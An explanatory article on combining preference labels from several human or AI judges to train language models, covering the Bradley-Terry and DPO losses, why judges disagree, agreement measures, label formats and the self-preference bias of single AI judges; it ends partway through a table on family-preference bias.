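# Combining several judges' preference labels to align language models with subjective judgements

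## How preference labels become a training signal

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge, either a person or an AI model, liked better. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and train language models on them to write more of what the judges liked. This training usually comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Imitation works poorly when nobody can write the one right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give tone, politeness and creativity as examples, and note that people often find it much easier to compare two attempts than to write an ideal one.

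When judges disagree about whether a joke is in good taste, there may be no way to check who is right, as there would be with a sum, but the developer still needs something to train on. A panel is a set of judges who label the same items, and an aggregation rule is the procedure that turns a panel's labels on an item into one training target. The most familiar aggregation rule is majority vote.

### Who supplies the labels

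InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, set the pattern for human labelling. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe its training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. The contractors later preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each.

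An earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also collected one label for most comparisons, to cover more of them. On a subset of items that several people had labelled, single labels matched the researchers' own verdicts 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority of three labellers.

In specialised fields such as mental health, researchers also ask experts, because a lay judge may miss what is dangerous in an answer. Researchers began using AI judges in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles, showed a model two answers to a harmful request, and asked it which answer was better according to one of the principles. Their team at Anthropic used these AI labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback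 (RLAIF), by analogy with RLHF, which uses human feedback. Much of its appeal was its low price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost about 6 US cents and a human label 67, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) brought AI labels to open-source developers, who had little preference data of their own. The researchers gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. A single judge, GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written standard for each level, showed it all four answers to a prompt at once and had it explain its scores. Each answer's four scores are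 averaged, and in any pair of answers the one with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared several preference datasets and found that UltraFeedback performed best overall. Training only on answers from the strongest, the middling or the weakest of the 17 models hardly changed the results, which suggests that GPT-4's judgements mattered more than the quality of the answers it judged. A successor dataset, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), still uses an AI judge and the same four aspects. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, describes RLAIF as now a default method. Its rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", which implies that AI labels are low-noise and high-bias.

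### From a vote to a probability

Suppose a user writes that her father died three weeks ago and that she still lays a place for him at dinner. Reply A is four sentences of sympathy, ending with a question about what he was like. Reply B is longer. It explains that such habits are common after a death, suggests ways to get through the evenings, and gives advice on finding a bereavement group. Neither reply contains a mistake. In a panel of five judges, judges 1, 2 and 3 prefer A, and judges 4 and 5 prefer B. The vote share of A, the fraction of the panel that prefers it, is 0.6.

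Training needs a link between verdicts like these and a numerical score for each answer. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. A vote share of 0.6 for reply A corresponds to a lead of about 0.41. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so preference labels can never show how good an answer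 is in absolute terms.

### The reward-model loss and the DPO loss

A reward model is a model that gives answers such scores. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, replacing its final layer with a part that outputs a single number, and adjusting it until the scores fit the labels. "Fit" here means making a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

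$D$ is the dataset of labels. Each entry holds a prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. The brackets contain the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the judge's verdict. The loss is small when the reward model assigns high probability to the recorded verdicts, and large when it assigns them probabilities close to zero.

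A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and treated each as a separate data point, their reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data) after a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The 36 pairs all came from one person's ranking of one set of answers, so they carried much less information than 36 independent verdicts would have. Labels from a panel of judges with similar tastes have the same problem.

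Once the reward model is trained, a second round of training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the reference model, the starting copy. For any scoring function $r$, the language model that best trades off high scores against drift has a known form:

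$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss produces the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

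$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model in training, and $s_\theta$ is the score without the $Z(x)$ term:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the rejected answer has the higher score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, for example, the scores correspond to a 60% preference for answer A over answer B once the model's odds of writing A rather than B have grown about 58-fold.

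### What the losses assume about judges

Neither formula includes a variable for the judge. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that a hidden scoring function exists and that each label is drawn from the probabilities it implies. Liu and colleagues describe this as assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism, and add that real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. The model allows for some disagreement, but only as chance variation around a single scale of quality. If A scores 0.41 higher than B, two in five labels should favour B, even though the model treats A as better for everyone.

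A majority vote removes even that information. It turns the five votes on the grieving user's replies into one hard label, which records only that A beat B. A 5 to 0 vote would have produced the same label.

| Lead of A over B | Predicted probability of A | Loss with one majority label | Average loss with all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
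| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

When the dataset includes all five votes, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the vote share. Training on the majority label alone removes this minimum, so the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead in score grows. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports the same effect in DPO, where training on hard labels pushes the predicted preference towards 1. In a real run, the other pairs in the dataset limit the scores somewhat, but this pair's label does not. Alternatively, a soft label gives the probability that an answer is preferred, here 0.6, but it requires a modified loss.

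Collecting one label per comparison, as the early OpenAI projects mostly did, also loses the split between judges. The label depends on which judge receives the item, so there is a two in five chance that the dataset records B as the winner. Over thousands of similar pairs, this random variation averages out, and the reward model can still learn something close to the vote share. But for any single pair, one label can't show whether a second judge would have disagreed.

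### Why judges disagree

Whether losing the split matters depends on why the judges split. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a judgement subjective when it has no unique objective truth behind it, and they warn that disagreement alone does not establish subjectivity, since one side may have a fact wrong. They had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. After they excluded two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers, pairs of judges who chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts, but all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insightfulness found the first more insightful.

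Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small sample of 21 hand-picked cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much a quality should count rather than about the quality itself. Factual accuracy is one exception. AI judges who chose different winners agreed on it only 64.2% of the time, so some apparent differences in taste are disputes about facts.

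Some labels are careless. Perhaps judge 5 skimmed the replies and would pick A tomorrow. Similarly, a judge with no real view may answer only because the task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls such responses non-attitudes, gives low consistency on repeat questions as a sign of them, and recommends excluding them or giving them less weight. Such errors have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out as the panel grows.

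Bias pushes labels in a particular direction for reasons unrelated to the answer's merits. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges are prone to favour an answer for its position, length or style. Bias can also be temporary, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines shifts that arise in a rater during labelling. Adding judges does not help if most of the panel leans the same way. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared different rater faults by corrupting simulated raters. Some scored at random up to three points off on a ten-point scale, some were consistently too harsh or too generous, and some avoided the extremes of the scale. A system trained on the raters' scores coped fairly well with the random errors and markedly worse with the other two faults.

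Judges can also disagree when they are attentive and even-handed. Judges 1 to 3 may think that a first reply to a bereaved person should mostly make room for her to talk, while judges 4 and 5 may think that someone who brings her grief to an assistant is asking for help and should get some. Both standards are defensible. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied experts' ratings in safety tests of mental-health AI and traced similar disagreement to the professional frameworks and norms the experts worked from. More training or closer attention would not make such judges agree. A contested item is a pair of answers on which competent judges disagree for reasons other than carelessness.

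The votes alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a version of this mathematically. Anonymous A-or-B votes determine the overall preference rate, but not whether the judges hold lasting, different views or had no clear preference and chose only because they had to. Asking the same judge twice helps identify lasting views, offering an option to abstain helps identify judges with no clear preference, and full identification requires both. If judges 4 and 5 choose B again a week later, carelessness becomes an unlikely explanation.

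Repeating a comparison does not separate bias from a defensible standard, since a judge who always favours the longer reply will favour it again. Showing the replies in the opposite order exposes a position bias, and Cao and colleagues counted a verdict on an attribute only if it stayed the same after the swap. A preference for length is harder to classify, because it might be a bad habit or a considered view that grieving people deserve a full answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to look for clues in which passages people skipped or reread, but still calls the source of disagreement a difficult question. The cause may be ambiguous items or unclear instructions rather than the judges, and the taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) includes both.

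### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. For a panel, one can average it over every pair of judges. The five judges in the example form ten pairs. Four of those pairs agree (the three pairs among judges 1 to 3, and the pair of judges 4 and 5), so agreement on that item is 40%.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often judges would agree by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers choosing between two options agreed with each other 72% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. In a test by Cui and colleagues, judges could also declare a tie, which lowers the chance rate to 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than pairs of humans agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%). As a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement,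 72% becomes 0.44 and 59.7% becomes 0.40, which puts the two results much closer together.

Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two judges, using each judge's own habits to work out the chance rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each judge kept the same overall proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two judges who each pick the first-shown answer nine times in ten will agree on about 82% of items without reading anything, and their kappa will be about 0. At the other end, two people who checked 51 pairs from the safety-refusal part of a benchmark, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), reached a kappa of 0.86 with a detailed rubric to follow.

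Krippendorff's alpha extends kappa's correction for chance to any number of judges. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It can be calculated with missing labels, which is useful when no judge has seen every item. It also works for scores, and can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

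A low value on any of these measures may come from careless judges or from contested items, and the remedy for one is wrong for the other. Developers who discard low-agreement labels are assuming that the judges were careless. When the summarisation researchers tried this, their reward model generally became less accurate. Removing the labellers with the poorest agreement did not help, and keeping labels given with low confidence was better than leaving them out.

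## Deciding what the combined label should represent

Suppose five judges vote 3 to 2 for reply A. Whether that is a good reason to train a model on A depends on what the combined label is for. If the judges are trying to establish a fact, the vote is weak evidence about it. If the developer wants the reply that most users would choose, the vote is a small opinion poll. An aggregation rule that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other, so developers can't assess its accuracy until they decide what the label should represent.

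Defining the target also means specifying whose preferences the label represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate this question from what a model should do with disagreement, and give a made-up example of why both matter. In one group, 80% of people favour option A, and in another group of the same size, 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall 50% right but misdescribes both groups.

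### Four possible targets

A hidden correct answer is a sensible target when all the judges are estimating the same fact, such as whether a summary contains an error. Suppose that each judge is right 70% of the time, that they err independently, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each vote for B divides them by the same factor. In a 3 to 2 vote for A, four of the five votes cancel out, leaving a 70% chance that A is correct, the same as after a single vote for A. A 5 to 0 vote would give 98.6%.

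This calculation is meaningless for the replies to the grieving user, because neither reply contains a mistake. If reply B had recommended a helpline that closed last year, the judges would be disagreeing about a fact, and the label of one judge who had checked would be better evidence than the labels of four who hadn't.

The majority's view makes sense as a target when a product must treat everyone alike, a poor choice does little harm, and the panel resembles the users. Here the majority prefers A, but five judges are a very small sample. If only 45% of users preferred A, a randomly drawn panel of five would still produce a majority for A about 41% of the time. The majority label also doesn't reflect the preferences of judges 4 and 5, on this pair or on similar ones, so users who share their view may never get the response they prefer.

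A developer who wants the full distribution of views keeps the 0.6. This suits questions on which the model could make use of people's disagreement, for example by asking the user what she wants. Wu and Bodhwani define a version in which a model should give each answer as often as a stated population does. Taken literally, this means writing replies like A 60% of the time and replies like B 40% of the time, which would match the panel but could still give many users the wrong reply.

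This target also requires candidate answers that differ in the ways people's preferences do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. If the candidates are all similar, the votes can't show who would have preferred a different kind of answer.

Finally, a developer may want an outcome acceptable to every group. This suits cases in which some users would find an answer harmful or insulting, not just second best. The five votes can't identify such an outcome because they show which reply each judge preferred, not whether the judge would accept the other one. If judges 4 and 5 find A a little thin but kind, while judge 1 finds B's advice cold enough to be hurtful, then A is acceptable to everyone. If judges 4 and 5 instead think A abandons someone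 who needs help, while the other three could accept B, then B is the better choice, although it lost the vote. The developer needs to know whether each judge finds each reply acceptable, and has to decide which groups count. Some voting rules are designed to protect groups, but Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that such aims also preserve the full range of opinion.

### What lies behind the splits

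If the combined label is meant to recover a hidden correct answer, a dissenting vote counts as a mistake, so it matters how often dissenters are mistaken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four human annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

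They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to disagreement in 20% and 32% respectively, and prompts with more than one reasonable reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which judges can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%.

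More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because these factors describe how the answers differed, and length can sway a careless annotator as well as a thoughtful one.

Standard reward models largely missed these splits. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores on a scale of 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify contested pairs. The standard models reached only 0.40 to 0.49 on their measure, where random guessing scores 0.5.

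Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help. One likely reason is that a single score per answer cannot distinguish a pair that all annotators rate as equal from one that splits them evenly, since both should produce a small gap between the two scores. Reward models that also predicted how much opinions of an answer would vary did better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

An AI judge named a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where people strongly disagreed (76.0%) as on pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%). When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who wants answers acceptable to every group might prefer the refusal, which this judge would usually rate lower. These tests used models from 2024, so the rates may be different now.

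Experts disagree too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine people who had scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. Lin and Hirota's team tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's exact scores. Without adaptation, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another 2%. After fine-tuning on a few of each expert's scores, its match rates ranged from 22% to 46%. These differences suggest that the experts had different standards, although a model of that size may simply be bad at reproducing scores.

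The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire. With one method of adaptation, adding these criteria to a description of the expert's background made the match worse for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 points. About three months after the original scoring, the experts scored some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These figures are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny. Still, the changes suggest that each expert's scores contain noise, in addition to the differences between experts.

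A vote can also suggest that judges disagree when they would have accepted either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI-written answers to 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged the three answers to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than picking a winner, and wrote a short reason. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support.

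| Answer | Prompts on which it is the single winner | Prompts on which most participants accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 |
| B | 36 | 80 |
| C | 14 | 73 |

Picking one winner for each prompt makes C look unpopular, although most participants accepted it on 73 prompts. A's lead is partly due to the arbitrary rule used to break ties on the 44 prompts that had no unique top answer.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the observed 79%. That figure therefore shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, not that they had converged on the same alternatives.

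The written reasons are better evidence. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted an answer about language and identity, because it explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private business. A developer looking for an acceptable answer would want to know about both answers.

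### Could most disagreement be noise?

The opposite view is that most disagreement is noise that developers should average away. There is good evidence that some of it is noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

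Suppose a judge picks her settled favourite with probability $q$ each time, independently of what she chose before. The probability that she gives the same verdict twice is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. If five judges all have a settled preference for reply A and are this noisy, they will still split 3 to 2 in its favour about one time in five. The split over the grieving user's replies could therefore arise without any difference in taste.

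Some disagreement also shrinks when annotators score the same texts again. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 texts. Correlations between annotators on these texts were no higher than 0.24 in the first round, but the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 in the second. In the second round, they agreed more closely with each other than either did with their own earlier scores, which is the opposite of what lasting personal standards would produce.

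Averaging labels does not remove a systematic bias, and inconsistent judges can have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* studied people who rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

If judges disagreed only because of noise, two judges would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself. Suppose judges 1 and 4 each choose their own favourite nine times in ten. Each will repeat her verdict 82% of the time. They will also agree with each other 82% of the time if they have the same favourite, but only 18% of the time if their favourites differ. A large gap between self-agreement and agreement with each other is therefore good evidence that an item is contested. Developers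 needn't label every item twice to look for this gap, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that even a small set of repeated items can help.

Judges may understand a question differently yet each answer it consistently, so repeat labels can't reveal the difference. The same paper gives the example of "helpful", which one judge may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Written reasons can expose the difference, and the remedy may then be to reword the question rather than preserve the disagreement.

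Reasons can also help to separate mistakes from defensible differences. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset, VariErrNLI, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label in one sentence, then judged in a second round whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it no longer defends it, but probably not if annotators who chose differently find it reasonable. However, people do not always know their own reasons. Lin and colleagues' experts wrote down their criteria after the scoring, and may have been rationalising.

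Evidence of stable differences between people is weaker. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared pairs of AI-written stories and agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. The paper argues that their choices weren't random, because their overall verdicts reflected coherent trade-offs between separate qualities. But a reader who likes a story may rate all its qualities generously, and coherence on one occasion doesn't show that the same reader would make the same choice later.

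*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) tested whether models could learn individual annotators' habits. One human checker found 45.5% of a trained model's explanations plausible for the annotator it was imitating, compared with 27.0% for a model that was only prompted. So the trained model did learn something specific to individual annotators, though some of it may have been writing style.

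Noise probably explains many close votes, especially where preferences are slight, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. How much of the disagreement is noise also depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a spectrum from tasks where disagreement comes from inattention or unclear guidelines to tasks where judges must draw on their own beliefs and experience. It recommends placing a task on this spectrum before deciding how to handle disagreement.

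### Choosing the label format

Labels can represent the intended target only if the form judges fill in collects the right information. Forced choice, which requires a judge to name a winner, is quick and works well when there is a correct answer. But it counts a judge with no preference as much as one with a strong view. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice can create the agreement that training assumes, because the data will always contain a winner.

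Allowing ties shows how often judges have no preference between two answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and let annotators declare a tie on each of five criteria. Annotators declared ties for 94.6% of pairs on safety, 72.4% on truthfulness, 42.7% on relevance and 38.4% on naturalness, but only 13.8% on overall quality.

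Twelve AI judges could also declare ties but did so far less often than people. Always giving the most common human verdict, which was usually a tie on safety and truthfulness, would have been right 66.0% of the time. Of the AI judges, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 68.8%. On safety in Yoruba, people declared ties on 92.5% of pairs, but three of the AI judges almost always chose one response and were right only 6% of the time.

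A developer who relies on the votes of several such judges may record a unanimous preference between two options that a person found equal. The five best AI judges agreed with each other but not with the human annotator on 8.9% of comparisons. In 57% of those cases, the annotator had declared a tie and the judges had all picked the same winner.

The human verdicts also have limits. One annotator labelled each pair, and a reviewer then checked the work. Annotators rated 95.1% of pairs as ties on naturalness in French and 2.5% in Hindi, which may reflect the habits of a few annotators more than the languages. The AI judges are also older than today's leading models, so the gap may have narrowed.

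The standard Bradley-Terry loss does not account for ties, so developers can discard them or count each one as half a vote for each answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded both ties and slight preferences, because people often changed their minds about the slight ones. This left 291 of 821 judgements. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they cover only the comparisons on which people had strong preferences.

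Scores can show that both answers are good or that both are poor, but they drift. Most of the scores that Lin and colleagues collected a second time had moved by a point, and a one-point change in either score can turn a 4 for A and a 3 for B into a tie. The choice of rating scale can also change how the trained model behaves, according to an experiment by Ali and colleagues cited by Chua and colleagues. Another option is to ask judges about separate qualities, since Cao and colleagues found that judges agree on these more often than on an overall winner.

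If the aim is a reply acceptable to every group, the simplest format is the one in *Hidden Consensus*, where judges mark each answer as acceptable or not. For the two replies to the grieving user, each of the five judges would give two marks instead of one vote, and the dataset would also record each judge's group.

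## What is gained and risked by relying on one strong judge

A developer can avoid combining labels by giving one capable AI model written criteria and training on its judgements, as Cui and colleagues did with GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. This is cheap and simple, but every label reflects the same judge's biases.

### The case for one judge

Low cost is mostly a reason to use AI judges in general, whether one or several. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two AI judges score 2,000 answers. They estimate that three human annotators per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At the average price they paid per AI judge, a panel of ten would have cost about $400. The saving from using one judge matters more when the judge must score every answer a model writes during training.

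A single judge also applies the same criteria to every pair, so a label does not depend on which judge received the pair. If the labels look wrong, the developer has only one prompt and one model to examine, and can change the prompt and relabel every pair. This works only if the model stays the same, and Soumik (2026) warns in *Judging the Judges* that the model behind a provider's model name may change over time.

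One judge can also give good results on matters of taste. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car. The judge's instructions came from a contest between two AI models. One wrote bad greetings that were hard to detect, the other tried to catch them, and each revised its strategy in response. The second model also learned from labelled greetings it had misjudged. It then served as the judge, giving each new greeting a reward of 1 or 0.

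For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model on 7,896 preference pairs produced by four AI agents. One agent argued for each greeting, another argued against it, a third weighed the arguments, and a fourth checked the verdict. The agents had different roles but may have shared an underlying model, so this was not a test of one judge against a varied panel.

The table shows the share of greetings that human evaluators rated as acceptable.

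| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Single judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then single judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

The single judge produced the best model, but only by 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per column, so these leads may be two and six greetings. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model did slightly better. The single judge's clearest advantage was that it worked without fine-tuning, while training with the reward model alone failed to converge.

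The human scores make the result more credible. The 22 evaluators, all native Chinese speakers, worked separately from the research team. On a scale of 1 to 3, they rated the single-judge model's creativity 2.65 on average and the reward-model version's 2.42, a clearer difference than in the acceptance rates. When the AI judge used in training scored the finished model, it accepted 96.6% and 93.4% of the greetings, slightly more than the people did.

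### Preference for its own answers

A judge may favour its own answers when they are among those it labels. Choosing them often does not prove bias, because a strong model may write better answers. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two judges from outside the group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to a question as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point.

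Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model, once in each order. The researchers measured how often it picked its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked an arbitrary answer both times when neither was its own.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% of pairs, below its baseline of 42.2%.

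Being good at judging did not prevent self-preference. Of the thirteen models that could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time, only three had a self-preference within 8 points of zero.

The baseline corrects for position bias and indecision, but it cannot show whether a judge favors its own answers because they are its own or because it prefers their style. A model that prefers short paragraphs will tend to both write and reward them. Similarly, Claude's negative score could mean that GPT-5 and Gemini overrated its answers. The distinction hardly matters for training, since the labels are skewed in the same direction either way.

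Other experiments suggest that recognition and style both contribute to self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng report that leading judges can recognize their own answers even without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but paraphrasing to remove all stylistic cues could reverse that reduction. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training both affect the bias.

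### Preference for related models

Excluding a judge's own answers doesn't solve the problem if answers from other models in its family remain. A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage, which are likely to share training data and preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. None of the 9,312 judgements included the judge's own answers.

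The researchers gave an answer 1 point if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the judge changed its mind when the order changed. Write $P(j,c)$ for the average score that the judge from family $j$ gave to answers from family $c$. The family preference for family $f$ is then

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

This compares the score a family receives from its own judge with the average score it receives from the other three.

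| Family of the answers | Score from its own judge | Average score from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
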